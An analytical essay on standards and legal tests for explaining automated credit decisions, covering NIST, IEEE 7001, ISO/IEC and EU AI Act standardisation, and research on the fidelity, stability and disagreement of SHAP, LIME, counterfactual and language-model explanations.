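In the United States, NIST publishes guidance. The IEEE, an international association of engineers, runs volunteer working groups. ISO and IEC are worldwide federations of national standards bodies, and their joint subcommittee SC 42 works on AI. CEN and CENELEC are the European equivalents, with members in 34 countries. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which is writing the standards for the AI Act.

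### What the verbs mean

Standards writers use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. A document with no "shall" can still be useful, but it sets no requirements that anyone could violate. If a software company tells a bank that it follows such a document on explaining models, the bank cannot show that the claim is false.

When a standard sets requirements, an assessor can check whether each one has been met. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, so a certificate shows a bank that its supplier has procedures, but does not show that the supplier's software can explain a score.

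A harmonised standard also contains requirements, but unlike the others it can give a provider a presumption of conformity.

### Guidance from NIST, the IEEE and ISO/IEC

In September 2021 NIST published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* as report IR 8312. Under the principles, an explainable system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, and the intended readers can understand these explanations. The explanations correctly reflect why the system produced the output. The system operates only in the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output.

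NIST separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, since a bank could accurately explain a bad refusal. Its principle about operating conditions also covers applicants whom the system was not designed to score. Suppose the bank built its scorecard from the records of salaried employees and the applicant is self-employed. A letter of reasons could explain her score clearly and accurately, even though the system should never have calculated it. Under NIST's principle, the system would have passed her file to a loan officer.

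NIST's principles describe a good system but set no thresholds. A critic could use them to argue that a bank's explanations are poor, but not to show that the bank had failed a test.

The IEEE's guide 2894, published in 2024, sets out an architecture for explainable AI. It covers the types of explanation method, the situations that call for them and ways to evaluate the results. The IEEE puts mandatory requirements only in its standards. Its guides offer options, so an outsider could not conclude that a system breaches this one.

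ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), known as TS 6254, is much more detailed. It lists what different groups want from an explanation, including "AI subjects" such as loan applicants, and covers an AI system's life cycle from inception to retirement. A company building loan software could use it at the design stage to choose between a readable model and a post-hoc method, and before release to evaluate its explanations. An annex warns that explanations can be too persuasive and that readers can see more in them than they contain.

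According to the introduction, these are methods that organisations "can use to comply with regulatory requirements". But under its stated scope, the specification only "describes" methods and "provides guidance" on when they apply. A company could consult the whole specification, choose the least informative method and still have followed it.

The definitions could cause more trouble. In the draft ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025, an explanation expresses either a "rationale" or a "justification" in a way humans can understand. A rationale identifies what actually affected the decision, while a justification only has to be sufficient for choosing that decision, "without assumption on the set of causes that have affected the decision process".

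Suppose a complex model refuses the applicant because of the shops she uses, but the bank writes that her balance is too low. If a low balance would be enough reason to refuse her, the letter is a justification, so it counts as an explanation under the draft. But the letter would break the US rule that reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor scored, and it would not meet the EU Court of Justice's demand for the principles "actually applied". Legislators who use the ISO/IEC vocabulary should therefore require a rationale, not just an explanation.

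SC 42 also wrote *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792), published in November 2025. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the standard specifies a taxonomy of "information elements", describes what each one means and relates them to the aims of different stakeholders. CEN and CENELEC have adopted it as a European standard, but that does not make it a harmonised one.

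A shared taxonomy like this would help a bank compare two suppliers, since both would mean the same thing by terms such as "intended use". An outsider could also notice if a supplier misused a term. But the taxonomy organises information about a system and doesn't set how much of it the supplier must give the bank or the applicant.

### IEEE 7001 and the refused loan

IEEE standard 7001, approved in 2021, comes closest to a test. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which they helped write. The draft covers loan recommendation systems as well as robots, and defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. An assessor checks whether a system demonstrably has the feature that a level requires.

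For users, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive version of it. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is a function that answers "what would you do if…?". Level 5 is undefined. For investigators, the levels run from a simple recording device to a full log of decisions and reasons, with tools for displaying it. Winfield and colleagues word these definitions for robots, and the loan examples below adapt them.

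| Reader | Level | What the bank needs | Evidence for the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant, as a user | 3 | An answer to "why did you refuse me?" | A reply to her showing 440 points against a pass mark of 540, and how far each input lowered her score |
| Applicant, as a user | 4 | An answer to "what if my balance were higher?" | An online form on which a balance of $14,000 produces an approval |
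| Auditor, as an investigator | 4 | A time-stamped log of inputs, outputs, decisions and reasons, in an open or industry format | The stored entry for her application, with her income, balance, score, refusal and the points for each input |

A sensible target would be levels 3 and 4 for the applicant and level 4 for the auditor. The bank has to aim for each of the applicant's levels separately, because the levels for users are not cumulative. For example, the bank could offer the online form without telling her why it refused her.

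The auditor's levels are cumulative, and level 3 requires the log to follow an existing open or industry standard. A bank that records every reason in its own private format therefore stays at level 2, even if the auditor can easily read the log. SC 42 is working on a general standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, which could supply the missing format.

The bank must also decide which group the applicant belongs to. The loan officer operates the system, so the bank could call the officer the user and treat the applicant as a member of the public. For the public, level 1 only requires the system to identify itself as automated, and the next levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. The applicant could then learn that a machine had scored her and what data it had collected, but not why she was refused.

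The overall threshold is very low. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, so a bank could comply by giving its loan officers a manual. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that simply calling a system compliant would be misleading. They want companies to publish the level for each group with the evidence, and to choose the levels based on an ethical risk assessment.

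An outsider can therefore catch a company that claims level 3 for users without having the function, but cannot object under the standard if the company never aimed for level 3. A law or purchase contract could fix this by requiring a particular level. For example, a bank could buy only software that reaches level 4 for investigators.

The check for presence also doesn't test the quality of the answers. The standard defines transparency as an "honest" transfer of information relevant to the causes of a decision, so deliberately false reasons would not qualify. But a post-hoc method can give wrong reasons without any intent to deceive, and the levels for users set no minimum fidelity. An assessor could therefore mark the requirement as met after reading a fluent answer, without checking whether it is accurate.

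Winfield and colleagues illustrate the method with two fictional products, a talking teddy bear and a vacuum cleaner for hospitals. For the vacuum cleaner, they record why its makers need the lower levels and why they don't need the higher ones. It would be useful for a bank to do the same. The examples show that someone can fill in the assessment, but not whether two independent assessors would award the same levels to a real scoring system.

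### How a standard gains legal effect

None of these documents gives a provider a presumption of conformity. In a reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission described how a standard comes to provide one. The Commission first sends a formal request to a European standards body, whose committee writes the standard. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and the request. The presumption begins only when the Commission, if satisfied with the result, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

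Since 1985, EU legislators have put the "essential requirements" for a product in the law and left the technical detail to voluntary standards. Most of the experience with this approach comes from physical products such as toys and machinery.

Each harmonised standard needs an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the law. If a company follows every clause of a cited transparency standard when it builds the bank's scoring software, a market surveillance authority must presume that the software meets the Article 13 requirements listed in the annex. The authority can still act if the software turns out to be opaque, but it has to justify doing so. A company that didn't follow the standard would have to demonstrate compliance in its own way.

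The Commission's standardisation request for the AI Act, revised in 2025, covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, but not Article 86, which gives the applicant a right to an explanation. JTC 21 is therefore writing a standard for what the software company tells the bank under Article 13, but has not been asked to write one for what the bank tells the applicant. A bank that buys software built to the standard gets no presumption that its letters to applicants comply with Article 86.

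### The draft on logging, transparency and human oversight

JTC 21 originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one draft, prEN 18229-1. ETUC reported that in December 2025 the committee still expected to release this draft for public comment on 23 January 2026. The committee then split it. A March record from the Serbian standards institute, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), shows transparency and human oversight together in their own part. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), Luxembourg's list of AI standards, showed three separate parts.

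| Part | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Out for comment from 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which became public in May, covers only logging. It sets requirements for choosing which events a system records, storing and protecting the logs, and describing logging in the provider's technical file and instructions for use. The events include those that help someone analyse a hazardous situation, notice a substantial change to the system or monitor it after sale.

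This would help an auditor more than the applicant. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the draft has a clause on recording the input data. For other systems, the provider uses the draft's general requirements to decide which events to log. The provider's own analysis may therefore determine whether the log shows that the bank sent $50,000 as her income. None of the headings under "events to log" mentions the reasons for an output.

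The bank most needs the standard on transparency. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it will contain "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for organisations that put AI systems on the market. Because it will include requirements, a provider could fail to meet it. But the standard is "not specific to any particular sector", so it is unlikely to specify how many reasons a loan applicant should receive or how precise the advice about her savings must be.

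It is also the last of the three parts to appear. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute, dates the draft to January 2027, six months after the German edition of the logging part. CEN-CENELEC opened the logging part for comment more than 15 months after the due date of 12 February 2025.

Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, ETUC reported. For the risk management standard alone, the committee's drafters were working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. The Commission also found so many problems with the cybersecurity draft that its drafters had to rewrite it. CEN-CENELEC's own *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports the Commission's urgent call for the "long-overdue" standards.

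The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the furthest advanced, so its schedule is a rough guide to the time still needed. Its comment period closed on 22 January 2026, and iTeh Standards' *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) shows that the final vote closed on 11 June, between four and five months later. If the comment period for the transparency part ends around February 2027 and the remaining steps take as long, members could finish voting that summer. The Commission would then have a few months to assess and cite the standard before the rules for credit scoring start on 2 December 2027, and software companies would have even less time to adapt their products.

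### If no standard arrives in time

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules for high-risk systems apply only once standards and other support were available. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply in December 2027 whether or not a standard is ready.

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. It can do this only if it has not cited a suitable standard in the Official Journal and does not expect to do so within a reasonable time. Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard.

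A provider that departs from a common specification must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, whereas it can disregard a harmonised standard without giving a reason. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specification.

Without a standard or a common specification, the software company has to interpret Article 13 itself. Providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance in any case, so the company would record its choices in the technical file and declare that it complies. An authority could still disagree, but both sides would be arguing from the article's general wording. The company therefore faces more legal risk, and the bank may receive quite different information from two suppliers.

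### Who sits on the committees

The Ombudsman's inquiry followed a July 2025 complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group argued that AI standard-setting is "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies", and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. When the group requested these documents, the Commission replied that it had none showing whom the experts worked for.

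That answer makes the charge hard to prove or refute. But companies that sell scoring software would clearly benefit from a standard that let them set their own tests.

According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), the recognised European organisations for consumers, trade unions and small businesses can join any working group with the same rights as other experts. They can also submit opinions on a draft, which all voters see while the ballot is open. In the technical committees, however, they are only observers. About 200 people registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, and ETUC lists six civil society organisations that took part. Equal rights in a working group help an organisation less if it can spare only one person for a dozen drafts.

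The Commission observes the drafting of standards but does not write them. In its reply, it reported that seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21, and that about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It can refuse to cite a standard that does not meet the law's requirements. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. These powers guard against a standard that contradicts the Act, but are less useful against one based on the weakest reading of a vague article.

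The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so its outcome doesn't show that the committees are balanced.

### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies finance themselves partly by selling their texts. The German edition of the transparency taxonomy costs €155.30 for 61 pages, according to DIN's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2026). DIN charges from €105.20 for the draft on human oversight, although anyone in a member country may comment on a draft during the public enquiry. A software company can easily afford these prices, but they are an obstacle for an applicant who wants to know whether the system that refused her met the rules, and the total is considerable for a small charity that follows ten drafts.

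The EU's Court of Justice removed part of this problem in March 2024, when it recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, which form part of EU law, in a case brought by the non-profit Public.Resource.Org. The Court took no position on minutes or lists of participants, as the European Ombudsman notes in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The ruling also doesn't cover documents such as TS 6254, which are not harmonised standards. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the EESC, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, calls for easier public access to standards in general.

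### Technical questions and political ones

The same body insists that standards must remain technical tools and must not regulate workers' rights. For explanations, that line is hard to draw. How to store a log securely is a technical question, but whether a bank may send a letter that one reader in ten misunderstands is a value judgment about how many confused applicants are acceptable. Even defining terms can involve such a judgment, as when the ISO/IEC draft allows a justification to count as an explanation.

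Defenders of the system first point out that officials and members of parliament rarely know what a scoring system can log or what a post-hoc method can deliver, while the people who build such systems do. This is a good reason to involve engineers, though the shortage of experts that the Commission complained about weakens it somewhat.

They also argue that committees can act faster than parliaments, but TS 6254, which only gives guidance, took more than four and a half years, while the EU took about three to get from the Commission's proposal to the AI Act. AI Standards Hub's *Objectives and approaches for explainability of ML models and AI systems* (2024) dates the start of the TS 6254 project to February 2021. Revising a standard may still be easier than amending a law, which matters when methods change every few years.

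The better argument for a standard is that it can give everyone the same test for explanations. A bank could compare suppliers, an authority could inspect them all in the same way, and a company would know in advance what it had to pass. These benefits depend on the standard including a procedure and a pass mark. If the transparency part only required providers to select and document a suitable measure, each would still set its own test, and the authority would have to overcome a legal presumption before it could object.

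## Testing whether an explanation is accurate

A standard can only set a pass mark for something a regulator can measure. Researchers have mostly measured the fidelity of explanations, their stability, and whether different methods agree. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another, and the tests need different kinds of access to the bank's model.

### Fidelity

If an explanation has high fidelity, someone who relies on it will predict the model's behaviour correctly. To test feature attributions, a regulator can build a simple predictor from the explanations and compare its predictions with the model's actual scores. A common measure is R²:

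R² = 1 − Σ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's score for applicant i, g(xᵢ) is the score predicted from the explanations, and f̄ is the model's average score. A value of 1 means the predicted scores match the model's scores exactly, and 0 means they are no more accurate than using the average score for every applicant.

Suppose the model gives four loan applicants 440, 500, 560 and 620 points, and the explanations predict 450, 490, 530 and 610. The squared errors add up to 1,200, and the squared distances of the model's scores from their average of 530 add up to 18,000, so R² is 1 − 1,200/18,000, or 0.93. Despite this high R², the explanations predict one of the four decisions wrongly. The pass mark is 540, so the third applicant got the loan with 560 points, but the predicted 530 points would mean a refusal. The regulator should therefore also count wrongly predicted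 decisions.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared SHAP with three other methods on real datasets, using this kind of measure. One was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs for slightly altered copies of a person's data. SHAP came first and LIME last, but SHAP led the other two methods by less than 0.1.

For this calculation, the regulator needs only the scores and explanations for a sample of applicants. It can check a counterfactual explanation with the simpler rerun test, which shows whether the suggested change leads to approval. This test requires the ability to submit new inputs and see the results (query access), but not access to the model's inner workings.

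An explanation can match the model and still give an incomplete account of the decision. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a credit model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. SHAP ranked a previous default 16th in importance among the 17 inputs. The loan grade, an internal rating that already reflected the applicant's credit history, ranked second. A letter based on this ranking would leave out the default even though it had affected the outcome through the loan grade. A regulator can notice this only if it knows how the bank produced the model's inputs.

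### Stability

To test the stability of a feature attribution, a regulator can change the inputs slightly and see how far the explanation moves:

relative change = Σ|φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x′)| / Σ|φⱼ(x)|

Here x is the original applicant, x′ is the altered copy, and φⱼ is the number the explanation assigns to input j. On the scorecard, the applicant's SHAP values are −40 for income and −80 for balance. If her income rises by 1%, to $50,500, they become −38 and −80, a relative change of 2/120, or 0.02. Suppose a complex model's values instead moved from −40 and −80 to −90 and −30. The relative change would be 100/120, or 0.83, and a $500 rise in income would have switched the main reason for the refusal from balance to income.

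The regulator needs query access for this test and the ability to rerun the bank's explanation software. Some methods draw random samples, so they can give different explanations for the same inputs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that this variation was 2.5 to 4.6 times as large for LIME as for SHAP.

Which method looks more stable depends on the index. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) gives LIME lower stability scores than SHAP throughout. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) uses a different index and reports 13.5 for SHAP and 17.8 for LIME on a dataset of personal incomes, against 85.0 for DeepLIFT, a method designed for neural networks. LIME's score also varies with the model being explained. On German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* gives LIME 0.79 with one type of tree-based model and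 0.64 with another.

A regulator also shouldn't demand that an input always count in the same direction. In Pratama and Tseng's model, income counted in the same direction for only 53% of applicants. Some of that variation was accurate, because the effect of a given income depends on how much the person wants to borrow.

### Agreement between methods

If nobody knows the correct attribution, a regulator might at least compare two methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they regarded as disagreement. Most cared about which inputs came top, in what order and in which direction. The researchers turned the answers into measures that compare each method's k most important inputs. The simplest is:

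feature agreement = number of inputs in both top-k lists / k

Rank agreement counts only the inputs that also have the same position in both lists, and sign agreement only those that also have the same direction. Suppose two methods explain the same refusal:

| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Balance, −60 | Balance, −70 |
| 2 | Income, −50 | Account age, −30 |
| 3 | Account age, −20 | Income, +10 |

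Both methods give the same top three inputs, so feature agreement is 3/3. The direction of effect matches for only two of them (sign agreement of 2/3), and the rank matches for only one (rank agreement of 1/3). The applicant's income counted against her in one explanation and helped her in the other.

Comparing two finished lists requires no access to the model, but a regulator that wants to produce its own list needs many queries. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) put the default at 500 model calls per explanation for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME. Explaining a sample of 500 refusals would therefore take 250,000 calls with SHAP or 2.5 million with LIME. Auditors without query access often build a mimic model from recorded decisions and explain that instead. Rawal and colleagues show that a bank could contest the result, because a different mimic can produce different explanations.

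### How often methods disagree

Of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree. To measure how common this was, the researchers compared six methods on four datasets: loan data (German Credit), records of criminal defendants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some people. Disagreement was stronger on the loan data, and at least as strong for neural networks as for a simple statistical model. On news articles, most pairs ranked the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. But on photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions of an image, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

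The team then showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose the version of SHAP about two-thirds of the time. Common reasons were that a method had a better theory behind it, was more recent, or gave an explanation that matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor basis for choosing, because a surprising explanation may be the one that reveals a fault in the model.

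Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb to choose, five had no way to decide, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity. The first two groups make up the 86% (12 of 14) described in the paper as relying on arbitrary rules or not knowing what to do.

Explanation methods still disagree on newer models. Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs overall but only one of their top three. The input that LIME ranked first came 11th in SHAP's ranking.

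Explanations also differ because models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same person. Across 20 datasets, at least one of the three most important inputs differed in 76.8% of pairs, and 8.0% of pairs shared none of the three. Two banks could therefore give the same applicant different reasons for refusing her, and both explanations could be accurate.

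Even on a single model, two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods handle missing inputs and interactions between inputs. Suppose people with low incomes usually also have low balances. A method that ignores this link gives the applicant's income −40 points on the scorecard. A method that accounts for it attributes a larger loss of points to income, because a low income makes a low balance likely.

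*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution depends on such assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Disagreement between methods is therefore evidence of a mistake only if they share assumptions. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since two methods with the same weakness can produce the same wrong list.

### When an explanation says nothing about the model

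An applicant may learn nothing from even a perfectly computed explanation about how the model treats other applicants, or how it would treat her in two years. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves this for several common methods.

Suppose the applicant knows only that the bank uses a decision tree. Once she learns her score, she can rule out every tree that would have given her a different one. Call the remaining set F_predict. The explanation lets her also rule out the trees that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves a set called F_explain. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample S of other people, the second set may allow fewer patterns of predictions than the first:

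Pr(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0

The notation "|S" means the predictions that a set of models could make for the people in the sample, and "⊊" means that the collection on the left is contained in the one on the right and is smaller.

SHAP fails this test for trees of unlimited depth. The applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on how the model scores people who share at least one of her exact figures, such as an income of $50,000. A deep enough tree could give someone with $50,001 in income and $4,001 in the account any score without changing the applicant's SHAP values. The same is true of any finite list of other people, and collecting more explanations does not solve the problem.

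An ordinary counterfactual fails too, because it shows the decision for only one other set of inputs. For example, the bank could replace its scorecard with a deep decision tree that also uses age, and still advise the applicant to have $14,000 in her account.

| Age | Income | Balance | Scorecard | Deep tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | $50,000 | $14,000 | Approved | Approved |
| 32 | $50,000 | $14,600 | Approved | Refused |
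| 34 | $50,000 | $14,000 | Approved | Refused |
| 34 | $55,000 | $14,600 | Approved | Refused |

The advice is a correct counterfactual for both models, so it passes the regulator's rerun. But if the bank uses the tree, the applicant will save for two years and be refused again.

Explanations become informative when the reader also knows that the model is simple enough. For a decision tree, knowing a limit on its depth is enough for both SHAP and counterfactuals. A counterfactual is also informative if the bank guarantees that it is the closest one, since everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual must then get the same refusal. Most software searches for a close counterfactual without proving that no closer one exists.

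The bank could also limit how quickly the score can change. Suppose it guarantees that the score moves by at most 10 points per $1,000 of balance and 5 points per year of age, and tells the applicant that she would score 560 with a balance of $14,000. Two more years could lower her score by at most 10 points, and an extra $600 by at most 6. She would still score at least 544 and get the loan, provided nothing else changed.

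Günther and colleagues' paper on explanation cards, which would state such limits alongside the explanation, gives a formal condition for a stable counterfactual. Each input must have a range that contains the suggested value, such that the model approves everyone whose inputs all fall within these ranges. A regulator that can only query the model could find a point where this fails, but would need to know the model's structure to prove that no such point exists. In a decision tree, for example, each final branch covers a fixed range of every input, so the regulator can read the ranges off the tree.

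These theorems concern what a reader can conclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether readers could draw probable conclusions, and they accept that post-hoc explanations are useful for finding bugs. The theorems also don't show that banks' models behave as erratically as the tree in the table. But an applicant about to spend two years saving needs more than a useful hint, so the bank should have to provide a guarantee about the model as well as an explanation.

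### When the bank chooses the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers who benefits from an explanation. A developer looking for a bug wants the most revealing explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan may face a complaint, so it has reason to prefer one that gives the applicant nothing to contest.

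The argument applies even to an honest bank, which has to choose a model, an explanation method, its settings and often a group of people for comparison. Several choices may be equally defensible. For each applicant in the German Credit dataset, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals with a common type of complex model. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. In a small artificial example, changing the comparison group moved almost the entire attribution from one input to another. Other researchers have shown that a provider can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

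An examiner who can query the model can check whether an explanation is consistent with it. An examiner who also has the code and training data can check whether the bank ran its explanation method properly. But neither examiner can show that the bank should have sent a different explanation, because a complex model has no single correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly.

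This is good advice for detecting discrimination. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) likewise argues that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. The advice is less convincing for recourse. The applicant cannot query the model, and an audit of the bank's decisions will not tell her how much to save. If rerunning the model confirms that $14,000 would have been enough, the bank's statement is true whatever its motives.

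The bank could still choose whichever of the 100 true statements draws the least attention to a questionable input. A regulator could limit this by requiring the statement with the smallest change, but it would have to specify how to compare $1,000 of savings with $1,000 of income. Bordt and colleagues suggest requiring interpretable models where the law does not allow this much discretion, though they knew of no research on how well such models work when interests conflict.

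### When a language model writes the explanation

A bank might use a language model to assess applications and ask it to explain its own decisions. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a way to test such explanations. The tester adds a detail to each case and records whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the detail. The score is the correlation between these two results.

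Suppose a tester adds a hobby to 100 loan applications, and the decision changes in 20 of them. The hobby appears in the model's explanations for 15 of those 20 decisions and for 25 of the other 80. The correlation between the hobby changing the decision and appearing in the explanation is 0.36. It would be 1 if the hobby appeared in the explanation exactly when it changed the decision. The tester needs to be able to query the model but doesn't have to look inside it.

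The evidence on whether models explain their own decisions accurately is mixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the explanations helped other models predict what the explaining model would do. Prediction accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) casts doubt on whether these explanations reflect the real causes of a decision and argues that the existing tests don't suit them. Even removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so if adding a detail changes the decision, that doesn't prove the detail was a reason for it. Both papers can be right, because explanations may be informative on average even when a particular one is wrong.

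A bank could instead let another system decide and use a language model only to put the reasons into words. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the main SHAP and LIME results for an applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount. The credit model had estimated a 94% risk of default, mainly because of the size of the loan. The language model's explanation left out the loan size and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing, all of which had lowered the estimate.

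This is one case with a small model, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. The researchers list three automatic checks that would have caught the error: whether the text names only inputs from the list the model was given, whether it gets their direction right, and whether it includes the most important one. If a letter fails, the bank can send a fixed template instead.

Even an explanation that passes such checks may not help. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) reports a large test based on seven sets of written rules, four for access to computer systems and three for eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had more than $100,000 in assets and owned a suitable home, either of which made it ineligible. A language model truthfully explained that the family's assets were too high, but if the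 family had spent some of the money and reapplied, it would have been refused because of the home.

Arunkumar calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if changing only the facts it cites, without changing the request itself, could lead to approval. To be valid, it must cite at least one fact from every independent reason for the refusal. A program can check this exactly, because the rules are known. The study covered 420 refusals, 20 language models and 141,750 explanations.

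In six of the seven rule systems, no single correct reason was enough in at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons. The strongest commercial models gave recourse-valid explanations for 92% to 99% of such refusals, while the smallest open models did so for 23% to 70%. When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, the commercial models averaged 84%.

Checking whether the stated reasons were true hardly helped to find the failures. These checks scored 0.48 or 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models that judged whether the reasons were correct scored 0.56 to 0.62. When Arunkumar instead asked them whether acting on the explanation would work, they scored 0.67 to 0.97.

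When the prompt asked for every rule that caused the refusal, the success rates of 14 open models rose by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking what the person should change did not help the three models tested with that question.

Recourse validity is a lenient measure because it counts any possible change to the cited facts, including changes not suggested in the explanation. Arunkumar also tested the exact changes proposed in explanations written for the applicant, and only 8% to 56% of them led to approval, depending on the model.

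The cases were artificial, and a language model identified the reasons in each explanation, though its verdicts matched a human's on 95% of a sample. The results also apply more directly to some lending decisions than to others. On a scorecard, a higher balance can make up for a low income, so one change may be enough to get an applicant approved. But many lenders also refuse anyone who fails certain rules, such as having no recent bankruptcy, whatever their score. If an applicant fails two such rules, a letter that mentions only one will mislead her.

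### What a law could set a threshold for

For models that give consistent answers, the rerun test for counterfactuals is ready for legal use, and the law could require every suggestion to work. If a regulator tests 500 randomly chosen letters from a bank and all of them pass, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of the bank's letters fail. Where fixed rules decide, the law could also require every letter to be recourse-valid. If a language model writes the letters, the law could require them to match the computed reasons, although this would test only the wording and not whether those reasons are accurate.

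The law could also set a threshold for the stability of counterfactuals if it specified the changes under which the advice must remain valid, such as the applicant being two years older and having up to 10% more savings. A bank that uses a scorecard or a shallow tree could prove that its advice meets the requirement. For a more complex model, the regulator could test a sample of these changes, which would catch many letters with unstable advice but could not prove that all the advice meets the requirement.

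R² and the stability of feature attributions are not ready to be used as pass-or-fail tests in a standard. A bank could raise its result by choosing a different index, sample or comparison group, so a standard would first have to specify all three. It would also have to justify its pass mark. Pratama and Tseng tested how far their model's own predictions moved when the inputs changed by 1%. The average shift was 7.8 percentage points, above the limit of 5 they had set, so the model failed. Nobody has yet shown at what level such instability starts to harm applicants.

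The law should not set a threshold for agreement between explanation methods, because a bank could meet it by choosing two similar ones. A regulator can still question a bank when its methods disagree. A law also cannot set a pass mark for finding the one true reason behind a complex model's decision, or rely on a language model's account of its own reasoning. If legislators want certainty about the reasons for a refusal, they have to require a model whose reasoning people can read.

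## Proposals for explanations that can be checked and used

A bank that keeps a complex model could at least tell the applicant how far she can rely on its explanation. Other proposals would give her evidence for challenging the refusal, or would stop banks from using models that nobody can understand. Critics of such rules would rather let banks use opaque models under close supervision.

### Explanation cards

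Günther and colleagues propose that the provider of an explanation attach a card that lists the circumstances in which the explanation holds and includes warnings against conclusions that do not follow from it. For example, an applicant would not have to guess whether the advice will still work when she is two years older.

Their sample loan card comes from a decision tree trained on an old German dataset, so the amounts are in Deutsche Marks (DM). The bank tells the applicant four things:

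- It refused the loan because she has no savings. She should open a savings account and build up 100 DM.
- The advice stays valid as long as her savings are above 100 DM and she does not open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
- Other changes, for example in her job or the number of people she supports, could lead to another refusal.
- The bank refuses similar applicants for the same reason and gives them the same advice. These are people under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings.

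The warning about the checking account may be the most useful part, because someone opening a savings account could easily open a checking account as well and would not expect this to put her loan at risk.

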